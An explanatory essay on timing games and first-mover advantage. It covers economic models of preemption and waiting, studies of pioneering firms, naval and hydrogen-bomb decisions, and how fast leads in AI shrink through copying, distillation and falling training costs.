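A company that has decided to launch a product still has to choose when. If it waits, the product may get cheaper or better, but a rival may launch first. Economists study this decision with timing games, in which each side can make one move, such as adopting a new technology, and chooses only when to make it.

L(t) is the payoff to the side that moves first, if it moves at date t, and F(t) is the payoff to the other side. Both include the effects of what the second mover does next, such as adopting the same technology three years later. L stands for "leader" and F for "follower", which economists use to describe the order of moves. In most of these games, the two sides start level.

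When the payoff from moving first at time t, L(t), is higher than the payoff from moving second, F(t), both sides want to go first, which leads to preemption. When F(t) is higher, both want to go second, which leads to a waiting game.

### Rushing to be first

Suppose two identical companies can adopt a new technology, and the first to adopt, in year t, earns L(t) = 10t − t², in millions of dollars. The technology is too expensive at first, so L starts at zero. It rises to a peak of 25 in year 5 as the cost falls, then declines because the company has missed too many sales. The second mover earns 16 no matter when the first one moves.

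A company with no rival to worry about would adopt in year 5. But if A plans to do that, B can adopt slightly earlier and earn almost 25 instead of 16. A then does better to adopt slightly before B, and this continues back to year 2, when adopting first also earns 16. Neither company wants to adopt earlier, because it would earn less than by coming second. So one company adopts in year 2, and both earn 16.

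Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms with equal payoffs, which they call rent equalization. The result does not generally extend to more than two firms. Hoppe (2002) adds in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this research, that if the two firms are identical, each is equally likely to go first.

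Preemption costs the companies $9 million here, because one of them could have earned $25 million without reducing the other's $16 million. They might agree to toss a coin for the right to adopt in year 5, which would be worth $20.5 million to each on average, but the loser would then want to adopt early anyway. In a model Jennifer Reinganum published in 1981, both firms commit to their adoption dates at the start, and Hoppe notes that the first mover then keeps its advantage.

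The gain from going first can disappear even if the companies discover the technology after year 2. Suppose they both learn of it in year 3, when L is 21, and each would earn only 11 if they adopted at once. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) follows Fudenberg and Tirole in treating this as a series of instantaneous rounds in which each company tries to move with the same probability. If M is the payoff from moving together, that probability is (L − F)/(L − M), which is 1/2 here. It is then equally likely that A goes first, B goes first, or both move together. The average of 21, 16 and 11 is 16, so each company again expects only what the second mover earns.

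If the companies differ, the one with more to gain from going first can keep part of that gain. Suppose B is good at copying and earns 21 by coming second, while A would still earn only 16. B would rather come second until year 3, when L reaches 21, so A can wait until just before then and earn almost 21. A rival that does well in second place puts less pressure on the first mover to go early.

The rush to be first also slows when each firm is unsure whether its rival can innovate. Hoppe reports a 1992 result by Hendricks that the first adoption then comes later and the first mover keeps some of its advantage.

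Some evidence suggests that preemption happens in practice. Genesove, whose work Hoppe describes, studied whether US daily newspapers adopted offset printing presses between 1964 and 1967. When one of a city's two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the presses than it would have been with a competitor. This fits the theory, although a city that had lost a newspaper may also have been a poor place to invest in new presses.

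### Waiting for the other side to move

Now suppose the second mover earns 30 because it can copy the first at much lower cost. L is unchanged, so going first is never worth more than 25. Neither company moves before year 5, because until then its payoff from going first is still rising, and it would earn 30 if its rival moved in the meantime.

After year 5, further delay is costly. If A were certain to adopt in year 5, B would wait and earn 30 while A earned 25. This is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse, with B adopting and A waiting, and two identical companies have no obvious way to decide which goes first.

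There is also an equilibrium in which both companies behave alike, and each chooses its date at random. For this to work, each must be indifferent between moving now and waiting a little longer. Waiting costs a company the fall in L, which is −L′ per year, where L′ is the slope of L. It also gives the rival time to move, and if the rival does, the company gains F − L. If λ is the rate at which the rival moves, the cost and the benefit are equal when

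λ = −L′/(F − L).

In year 6, L is 24 and is falling by 2 a year, while F − L is 6. Each company therefore moves at a rate of 1/3 a year, or about a 3% chance each month. By year 7, the rate rises to 4/9. Steg and Thijssen derive the same formula for companies whose future profits are uncertain, using the expected fall in L.

Half the time, neither company has moved by about year 6.4. In year 10, L reaches zero, so a company that still hasn't moved gives up. There is a 1 in 36 chance that both give up and earn nothing, even though both would have gained if either had adopted earlier.

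Each company expects to earn 25 on average, the same amount it could have earned by going first in year 5. The losses from delay cancel the second mover's extra 5, so neither company benefits from it. Two sides that would both benefit from stopping a dangerous activity can also end up waiting for each other.

### Learning from whoever goes first

A second mover often does better because it can see whether the first mover succeeded. Suppose a project costs 1 and works with probability p. If it works, the first mover earns 3. The second mover can then do the same project at the same cost, knowing that it works, but earns only 2.4 because the first mover has already won some customers. If the project fails, the second mover spends nothing.

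The pioneer can expect 3p − 1, and the second mover can expect p(2.4 − 1), or 1.4p. Waiting is therefore better if p is below 0.625. Compared with the pioneer, the second mover gets 0.6 less if the project works but avoids losing 1 if it fails.

If p is below 1/3, the pioneer expects to lose money and nobody should start. If p is between 1/3 and 0.625, the project is worth doing even for the pioneer, but each side would rather let the other go first. The table shows how long this can delay the project if each year of waiting reduces its value by about 10% and both sides choose their dates at random, as in the symmetric equilibrium above.

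| Chance it works | Pioneer expects | Second mover expects | Average delay before anyone starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 years |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 9 years |

A company with no rival to learn from would start at once in all three cases. The delay arises because the pioneer takes the risk and its rival learns from the result without sharing that risk. When p is 0.5, if the second mover paid the pioneer an average of 0.1, both would end up with 0.6. Neither would then mind going first, and both would be better off than if they waited for each other. But the second mover has to commit to the payment in advance, because once it has seen the result it has no reason to pay.

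Raising the cost of copying can also stop rivals from waiting for each other. When p is 0.5, the second mover loses its advantage if its costs rise above 1.4. The actual cost of copying varies widely between technologies.

Hoppe-Wewetzer (2000), in *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty*, added this kind of learning to Fudenberg and Tirole's model. A new technology is either good or bad, and both firms know the probability that it is good. Once one firm adopts it, everyone learns which it is. Above a critical probability, the firms race to adopt and earn equal payoffs. Below it, the first firm adopts at the date that suits it best, and the second earns more.

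A slightly less promising technology can therefore leave both firms better off. This can happen when an early first move hurts the second mover by taking its customers for longer. Suppose L(t) is still 10t − t² but F(t) is now 4.9 + 4t. In year 5, the first mover would earn 25 and the second 24.9. This small gap is enough to make each firm want to go first, and the earlier they go, the less either role is worth. They stop preempting each other only just before year 1, when both earn about 8.8.

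If F were 0.2 higher at every date, one company could adopt in year 5 and earn 25, while the other would earn 25.1 and have no reason to preempt. In Hoppe-Wewetzer's model, a small fall in the probability of success can also switch the firms from racing to waiting, because preemption is worth less when the technology may fail.

In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adoption reveals the technology's true quality, and there is some chance that every firm waits forever. Kapur changed the model so that each adoption gives only partial information about quality. The remaining firms then update their estimates and start waiting for one another again.

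### Waiting for a better version

A company may also wait because the technology is still improving. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964. Hoppe cites Doraszelski's argument that firms sometimes let a new technology mature before adopting it, which may explain such delays even without rivalry.

When a firm has a rival, the best time to launch depends on whether being early is worth more than having the better product. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies two firms that can each launch one product, whose quality improves the longer they develop it. After the first launch, the second firm does best to keep developing for a certain time and then launch something better. If the first launch comes very early, the second firm earns more than the first. As the first launch moves later,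 the firm that earns more changes at most once.

If L and F cross before L peaks, the firms race, as in the example where F was 16. If they cross after L peaks, one firm launches a basic version at the peak of L and has the market to itself until the other launches a better one. The second firm earns more in total, so the first would rather have been second. Still, the first firm loses nothing to preemption, because it launches at the best date for going first.

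Dutta and colleagues argue that an established firm may have to go first because its new product would replace sales it is already making, even though this might seem a reason to go second. A newcomer has no old product to protect, so its best date for going first comes earlier. If the newcomer lets that date pass without launching, the established firm can infer that the newcomer means to go second, and its best response is to go first itself. The newcomer launches first only if the old product is profitable enough. This reasoning requires each firm to infer a good deal from the other's failure to launch, and a real newcomer might have missed its date because it was running late.

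Dutta and colleagues also give an example in which the second mover does better if customers differ enough in how much they value quality. In *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition*, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube (2001) found that if improving the product costs little, the firms race to be first and earn the same. If it costs a lot, each waits for the other to move first, and the second mover's advantage grows as research becomes more expensive.

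When research is expensive, both firms launch early and close together, so the first has little time alone in the market. The second pays for research longer but keeps the better product permanently.

### Investments that cannot be undone

Uncertainty can make waiting valuable even when there is nobody to learn from. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $120 million today. Next year it will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal probability. Investing now gives an expected gain of $20 million. A company that waits can invest if the value rises, gaining $80 million, and decline if it falls. Ignoring interest, waiting gives an expected gain of $40 million.

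The extra $20 million comes from being able to avoid a bad investment. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it exists only if the company cannot get its money back after investing. A rival can destroy this value, so the company should invest now if there is more than a 50% chance that someone else will take the whole project during the year.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) examines this conflict for two companies that can each start research towards the same patent. The patent's value changes randomly. Once a company starts, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to make it gets the patent's full value.

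Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and the patent's value has no upward trend but fluctuates by about 20% a year. By Weeds's formula, a company that has no rival and would succeed almost immediately should wait until the patent is worth about 1.86 times the cost of the research. With an equally fast rival, competition eliminates the option value of waiting, so one of the two invests as soon as the patent is worth what the research costs.

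If research is slower, the companies may instead wait longer than a company with no rival would. Investing first then gives only a small head start, and it makes the rival invest sooner, because the rival now risks losing the patent while it waits. Each company may hold back for fear of starting a race, until the patent is so valuable that they both invest at once. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race and then sprint when one of them tries to break away. This joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is more uncertain.

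In this case, both companies wait because the current situation suits them, whereas in a waiting game each would hope that the other goes first. If they could cooperate fully, they would start one project earlier and the other later. Joint delay is also fragile, because whenever it is possible, early preemption is an equilibrium too. If each company expects the other to stop waiting, one of them will move early, even though both would earn more by waiting.

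### When waiting pays only for a time

The same contest can change from a waiting game into a race. Steg and Thijssen give the example of two coffee shops in one town that run similar franchises and make no profit because they compete on price. Either can pay to switch to a different franchise. If one does, each shop has a market to itself, but the shop that keeps its franchise gets this benefit without paying to switch.

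Suppose staying would be worth $100,000 and switching $90,000 after costs. Each shop wants the other to switch. If the new franchise becomes more popular and the value of switching rises to $120,000, each wants to switch first. When profits change at random, this can always happen before either shop has moved, so a shop that waits for its rival may have to race it.

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) finds that when early entrants benefit those who follow, firms enter a market too late because each hopes to follow. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023), the second firm has lower costs, but going first can also be profitable. Depending on market conditions, the firms may wait for demand to grow, compete to enter, wait for each other or enter at random.

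In all these waiting games, delay hurts the players and the reward goes to whoever moves second. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) studies a case in which delay is profitable but moving last is harmful. Two shops sell the same product from stock they bought before its wholesale price went up. Each must eventually raise its price, but profits as long as it can sell the old stock at the old price. If one shop raises its price, customers move to the other, which may then run out of stock and lose their goodwill.

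In a simple version, each shop must raise its price by week 10 and earns $1,000 for each week it waits, whether or not the other has raised its price. The shop that raises its price second pays a $4,000 penalty. There is no equilibrium in which the shops choose definite dates. If one plans to go before the other, it can gain by waiting a little longer and still going first. If both plan to go on the same date, each can avoid the risk of the penalty by going slightly earlier.

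The shops therefore have to choose at random when to raise their prices. Neither does so in the first six weeks, and each is equally likely to do so at any moment in the last four. During those four weeks, waiting another week earns $1,000 but adds a 1/4 chance of a $4,000 penalty, so the gain equals the expected loss.

Stańczak and Struski assume that each shop fixes its date in advance and that the penalty applies as soon as its rival moves, even if the shop follows a moment later. If the shops could change their plans freely, the equilibrium might not survive. No one has yet tested the theory against data, though Stańczak and Struski suggest it could apply to companies that put off maintaining their machines or have a limited reserve of AI computing time to use up.

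The delay depends on the profit from waiting and the penalty for being last. If the shop still charging the low price earned twice as much after its rival moved, neither shop would raise its price before about week 7.2. If the penalty were $8,000 and the weekly profit stayed at $1,000, either shop might raise its price as early as week 2.

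## What past technologies show about going first

In theory, going first can help or hurt, depending on what the rival does next. Companies have launched enough new products for researchers to count how often going first helped. Navies and governments have faced the same choice less often, but with more at stake.

### What a company gains and loses by going first

In the 1970s, business schools taught that the first company in a market could expect to stay ahead, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) questioned this. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) later argued that going first helps only if something specific protects the pioneer from those who follow.

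Going first may protect a pioneer from later rivals in four ways. The pioneer can secure scarce resources and win customers who then find it hard to switch. It may also be able to keep its lead in technology through patents, secrecy or the lower costs that come with experience. And if a product becomes more useful as more people use it, the pioneer has the first chance to gather users.

Besides learning from the pioneer's research and product, later companies may be able to skip the pioneer's version by using a newer technology. The pioneer may also respond slowly, because it has put its money into old equipment or because a better product would take sales from its existing one. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer, a smaller alternative to the mainframe, and then failed when personal computers took over the market.

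### Counting the pioneers that failed

Early studies found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average. Many of these studies used PIMS, a database in which companies reported their own history. PIMS left out companies that had gone out of business, and 52% of the companies it included described themselves as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used magazines and books, many published when the products were new. They identified the pioneer, the first company to sell, in each of 36 product categories, from cameras and chewing gum to personal computers. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it had stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. They also identified each category's "early leader", the company with the largest market share when sales first grew quickly. On average, early leaders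 entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in categories that began after the Second World War.

| Outcome | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, nearly twice the average for all 36. Golder and Tellis think leaving out failures explains about half of the difference between their 10% and the earlier 30%. The rest probably comes from mistakes about who was first. For instance, a company called MITS was already selling a personal computer in 1975, but many people think of Apple as the pioneer.

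The comparison with early leaders is weaker evidence than it looks. An early leader is by definition a company that has already overtaken its rivals, so the figures for early leaders leave out the followers that failed. Golder and Tellis removed the survivor bias for pioneers but left a similar bias for followers.

They examined about 500 brands in 50 categories, or about ten per category. As a rough comparison, a brand chosen at random from ten that share a market has an average share of 10% and a 10% chance of being the leader. The pioneers did almost exactly that well. The 500 brands may not include every company that entered, but going first seems to have made little difference on average, rather than being a mistake.

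Golder and Tellis classify Xerox as a follower because 3M and others were already selling copying machines when it entered in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis argue that if every subcategory counts as a separate market, anyone can call a market leader a pioneer, and no evidence could then disprove the theory that pioneers have an advantage. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would only raise the number of pioneers that led their markets from four to five out of 36.

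A fairer test compares pioneers with early followers, including those that failed. *Order of market entry and survival risk* does this with a sample that includes 55 pioneers of really new products. Pioneers were more likely than early followers to survive if the product was a modest improvement on existing ones, but not if it was really new. With a really new product, the pioneer knows less about what customers want and whether the technology will work.

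The pace of technical progress also matters. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, finds that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later companies had much better technology available. A pioneer can also move before its suppliers are ready. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips, in which companies that went first did badly if other firms had not yet perfected the materials their machines needed.

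Market share is also a poor guide to profit. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that pioneers in the PIMS database were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. In 1997, according to UCLA Anderson Review, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that studies were far more likely to report a pioneer advantage if they measured success by market share. The two researchers found no evidence of an advantage when they set aside market share and several other methods they distrusted.

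Even with good data on profits, the benefit of going first is hard to measure because companies choose whether to do it. A company with excellent engineers may be more likely to pioneer a product and also more likely to succeed with it. Researchers who simply compare pioneers with later entrants can therefore mistake the effect of skill for the benefit of being early.

In 2026 Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He still thinks a small start-up's only good option is to pioneer a market, or at least a niche within one, while an industry giant should probably aim to be a fast follower. IBM, which already dominated the market for punched-card machines, was a fast follower in mainframe computers. Remington Rand sold its first mainframe in 1951. IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955.

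### What it costs to copy a product

A follower's advantage depends on how cheaply and quickly it can copy. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises a study that Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published in 1981, which used company figures on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Legally copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, although this varied considerably between products. These costs include building a factory and starting to market the product, which a copier also has to do, so it probably saves mainly on research.

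Suppose a company spends five years and $100 million on a new product, and a rival starts copying it on the day it goes on sale. At these average rates, the rival needs three and a half years and $65 million. The pioneer has the market to itself during that time, but then faces a competitor that has $35 million less to earn back.

Cheaper copying also makes rivals more likely to wait for each other. In the earlier example of a project that might fail, both sides paid the same cost, and waiting was better if the chance of success was below 62.5%. If the second mover pays only 65% of that cost, the threshold rises to 80%.

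Patents offered less protection than many economists assumed. Rivals copied about 60% of the patented products within four years. Mansfield estimates how much patents raised the cost of copying 33 of the products. The increase was less than 20% for 23 of them, but the cost at least doubled for six. Patents made the most difference for drugs.

All 48 products reached the market even though rivals could copy them, so cheap copying does not always stop companies from going first. But the sample leaves out any products that companies abandoned because they expected rivals to copy them.

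Competitors now respond much faster than they once did. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major new products, in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

### Why Britain let France build the first ironclad

In the mid-nineteenth century Britain had the world's largest navy and little to gain from making its own ships out of date. It usually let a rival introduce a new type of warship, then built better ones in greater numbers. This resembles covering in a yacht race, where the leader copies the moves of the boat behind, except that Britain was far enough ahead to see what the rival was building before responding.

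Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, argued in 1858 that a country with so many valuable ships should not introduce a new type that would force it to replace them. But once a foreign power introduced one, Britain had to respond.

That same year, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, carried out the review of French naval power that opens Breemer's *The Great Race*. France had begun work on Gloire, a wooden ship with iron armour about 12 centimetres thick. It was the first ocean-going ironclad, and Britain had only wooden battleships to send against it. The Historical Marker Project's *Beware of the Wolf* recounts that Napoleon III compared Gloire to a wolf among sheep.

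In January 1859 Sir John Pakington, the minister in charge of the navy, announced an emergency building programme. Its most important product was HMS Warrior.

| | Gloire | Warrior |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | March 1858 | May 1859 |
| Completed | August 1860 | October 1861 |
| Hull | Wood | Iron |
| Displacement | About 5,600 tons | About 9,100 tons |
| Top speed | About 13 knots | About 14 knots |

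The French and British ships each took about 29 months to build, and Britain finished 14 months after France because it had started that much later. But in the same time Britain built a much larger ship with an iron hull. It copied the idea of an armoured ocean-going ship and combined it with its own experience of building in iron. France could not easily copy the iron hull in return. Nine of the next ten ironclads it ordered had wooden hulls, partly because French industry could not supply enough iron.

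For those 14 months, Britain led the naval race overall but trailed France in the newest type of ship. Britain could accept this because France had only one ocean-going ironclad in service until Warrior was ready, and one ship was unlikely to win control of the Channel from the whole British fleet. By the end of the decade, Britain also had the larger ironclad fleet.

Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that understanding the race requires considering French politics and diplomacy, the divisions in Britain's governing coalition and the uncertainty that rapid technical change created. Britain's success therefore owed something to events in Paris and London as well as to its decision to wait.

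### Why HMS Dreadnought is harder to judge

In 1905 Britain was still ahead at sea, but this time it went first. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, approved HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns, when most had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Steam turbines let it reach 21 knots, about three more than older battleships. Britain began building it in October 1905 and had it in service by December 1906, partly by using guns and turrets already finished for other ships.

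According to 1914-1918-online, Dreadnought made all other battleships obsolete. Britain had well over twice as many modern battleships as Germany, but most of this lead now counted for much less, so Germany could compete to build the new type from a more equal start.

Fisher's supporters argued that the new type was coming anyway, since the United States and Japan had both planned ships with many heavy guns. If either had built one first, Britain would have had a large fleet of outdated ships and none to match it. Going first also gave Britain a head start in building the new type, at little extra cost per ship. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its own dreadnoughts could use it, and finished the work only in 1914.

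David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, disagreed in 1908, arguing that nobody else had been building dreadnoughts and that Britain could have outbuilt any country that started. This had been Walker's policy fifty years earlier.

Building times partly support Lloyd George. In December 1906 Britain began HMS Bellerophon, a later dreadnought, and the United States began USS South Carolina, one of its first two. Britain completed Bellerophon in early 1909, about a year before the Americans completed their ship. This suggests that Britain could have waited for the Americans to start and still finished first, although building Dreadnought had given it useful practice. Germany, the more dangerous rival, built its first dreadnought in just over two years, about as long as Bellerophon took, so Britain would have had less time to spare if Germany had moved first.

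If Britain had waited for a rival to go first, its older ships might also have lost their value more gradually. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* points out that turbines set Dreadnought apart from its American and Japanese counterparts. The American South Carolina was essentially an older design with its guns rearranged, and it could easily sail with older battleships.

Britain did stay ahead, with 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service in August 1914 to Germany's 17. But it had to pay for that lead from the beginning, and in 1909 fear of German shipbuilding led it to order eight in a single year. Britain could win a dreadnought race, but whether it needed to start one depends on how soon a rival would have done so. The American programme alone did not make starting urgent.

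### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the test within days. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, which can release hundreds of times more energy.

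In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met under Robert Oppenheimer to consider developing a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They recommended making more fission bombs instead.

Six of the eight wanted the United States never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that an American weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that if the Soviet Union used one, America's fission bombs would be about as effective a response as hydrogen bombs would be. Their argument was therefore for holding back whether or not the Soviet Union did the same.

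The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that existing instruments could detect a test that broke the pledge, and that the stockpile of fission bombs would protect the United States if another country did break it.

The heads of the US armed forces considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build one, and they told him it could. On 31 January 1950 he announced that American work would go ahead.

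The table shows the main tests that followed. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had a force of about 0.02 megatons.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, a full hydrogen device too big to use as a weapon | 10.4 |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 |
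| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that used some fusion, but with a limited design | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a more practical hydrogen bomb design | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 |

The United States was ahead and moved first, and the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb three years after Mike.

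### Would waiting have been safe?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in his book *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice. He thought the Soviet Union would probably have moved more slowly without an American programme to spur it on. He also considered a bad case in which the Soviet Union did not slow down and still tested its full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, while the United States started its own programme only when the Soviet test of August 1953 alerted it.

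The actual dates suggest roughly how far behind the United States would have been. Mike came 33 months after Truman's decision. If the same work had started in August 1953, it would have finished in May 1956, six months after the Soviet test. Bravo came 49 months after the decision, so on the same schedule it would have come in September 1957, nearly two years after the Soviet test. Bravo may be the fairer comparison, since the Soviet bomb could be dropped from an aircraft.

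York thought the United States would have been safe during such a gap because of its other weapons. King was about 25 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and the United States already had bombers that could deliver such weapons. By later estimates, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. Soviet leaders who used a hydrogen bomb would still have faced the destruction of their own cities.

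Truman had to decide without knowing how events would turn out, as York later did. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, about four years later than it actually did. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American atomic bomb and knew about early ideas for a hydrogen bomb, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. Officials who learned of his confession had reason to fear that the Soviet programme was further along than it was.

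York's bad case also assumes that the Americans would have worked as quickly after a late start. They succeeded only because Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, after calculations had cast serious doubt on the earlier one. Nobody could have counted on finding the same idea on schedule. A later team might have taken longer, although it would have had better computers and more experience with fission bombs.

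Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a serious objection to the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed. It is a weaker objection to York's bad case, in which the Soviet Union goes ahead anyway.

It is less clear how much the Soviet Union learned from the American tests. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that radioactive debris from the Mike test could have revealed how the bomb worked. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied that his scientists had obtained useful information this way. If the Soviets did learn from the debris, the test helped them catch up, and the United States would have lost less by waiting than the actual dates suggest. Even if they did not, the test showed them that a ten-megaton explosion was possible.

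York's argument is weakest on politics, because counting bombs can't show how people would have reacted to a Soviet lead. A lead of one or two years might have alarmed America's allies or made Soviet leaders bolder, even if neither side could have attacked without suffering disaster.

The charge of hindsight applies mainly to York's timetable. The committee argued in October 1949, without knowing the later dates, that fission bombs would be an adequate response. York argues convincingly that the United States would have survived a wait, but less convincingly that Truman could have known how long it would last.

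### When a leader can afford to wait

A leader that waits may fall behind for a time, as Britain did for 14 months after France completed Gloire. How long this lasts and how dangerous it is depend on the leader's industrial reserve, how much warning it gets and what it can fall back on.

An industrial reserve is the spare capacity to build something quickly once the leader decides to. Britain had shipyards that could already build large iron hulls. The United States had nuclear laboratories, reactors and experienced weapons designers. IBM had factories, customers and a large sales force. Money alone may not be enough, because a company that has to hire experts and build factories after its rival succeeds will take much longer. Waiting can therefore suit a large company but ruin a small one.

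Warning time depends on how early the rival's work becomes visible. France needed more than two years to build Gloire, and Britain started Warrior 15 months before the French ship was finished. American plans for battleships were public because Congress had to approve them. Hydrogen bomb research was secret, so the United States could rely only on detecting tests. The limited Soviet design of 1953 would have given more than two years' warning of the full one, but the Soviet Union might have gone straight to the full design, and American leaders would then have learned of it only when it exploded. Companies are often in a similar position and may learn of a rival's product only when it goes on sale.

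A fallback protects the leader while it is behind, and it is more reliable if it does not have to defeat the new technology directly. American bombers could still destroy Soviet cities after the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb, so the fission stockpile would have kept most of its value as a deterrent. Britain's wooden ships, however, had to fight ironclads, and they could make up for their weakness with numbers only while France had very few ironclads. A fleet of foreign dreadnoughts would have put Britain's older battleships in the same position, which is the best reason to think Fisher was right to build dreadnoughts first.

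## How fast a lead in AI shrinks or grows

Whether a leader can safely wait also depends on how long its lead will last. In AI, followers close the gap by copying and by training models more cheaply. The leader may widen it again by using its own AI for research, learning from its users and spending its revenue on hardware.

A simple model shows how these forces combine. Suppose the leader's larger budget adds 10 points a year to its lead on some scale of capability. For every point of lead, copying removes c points a year, because a bigger lead leaves more to copy. The leader's better AI adds f points a year for every point of lead, because it speeds up the leader's research. If the lead is G, it changes each year by

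10 + (f − c)G.

If c is 1.5, the lead settles at 10 points when f is 0.5, at 20 when f is 1, and at 40 when f is 1.25. If f reaches 1.5, the lead never stops growing. A growing lead may therefore only be approaching a higher limit, so a few months of growth are not enough to show that followers can no longer catch up.

### How followers catch up

Followers can learn from published research which methods worked. If a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training. Rivals can study the model, adapt it and build on it.

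A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to the leader's model and training its own model to answer in the same way. Sequoia Capital, a US investment firm, argues that distillation does not explain all of China's progress in open models, because Chinese companies also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. But distillation does shorten the expensive last step from a strong model to one that is nearly as good as the best. When the leader sells access to a better model, followers can also use it to train better models of their own. The leader can make distillation much harder by keeping a model to itself, but then it can't earn money from selling that model or learn from customers.

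A thief who copies a model's parameters has the model at once, but may not know how to train the next one. A researcher who changes jobs brings that knowledge, including which approaches failed, but not the model.

Each year, it also takes everyone less compute (calculation by computer chips) to train a model to a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed falls. One estimate is that it falls to a third of the previous year's level for the first stage of training, and another is that it falls to a tenth for the whole process.

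These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a poorer company needs to catch up. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the compute needed to match the leader's current model falls to a third each year, the follower can match it in about two years without buying more chips. If the follower's compute also grows 3.3 times a year, about as fast as the total number of AI chips, catching up takes about one year. With the more optimistic estimate of training costs, it takes about eight months.

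Some followers have caught up faster than that, which suggests that copying helps them too, though a company's total spending is only a rough guide to what it spends on one model.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers mostly measure catch-up times on open-weight models, because anyone can test them. They check when a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own computers, first matched the score of the best open model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. Both lags are far shorter than the 3.4 years that competitors took, on average, to enter the markets for major new products from 1967 to 1986.

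The lag is longer for some abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

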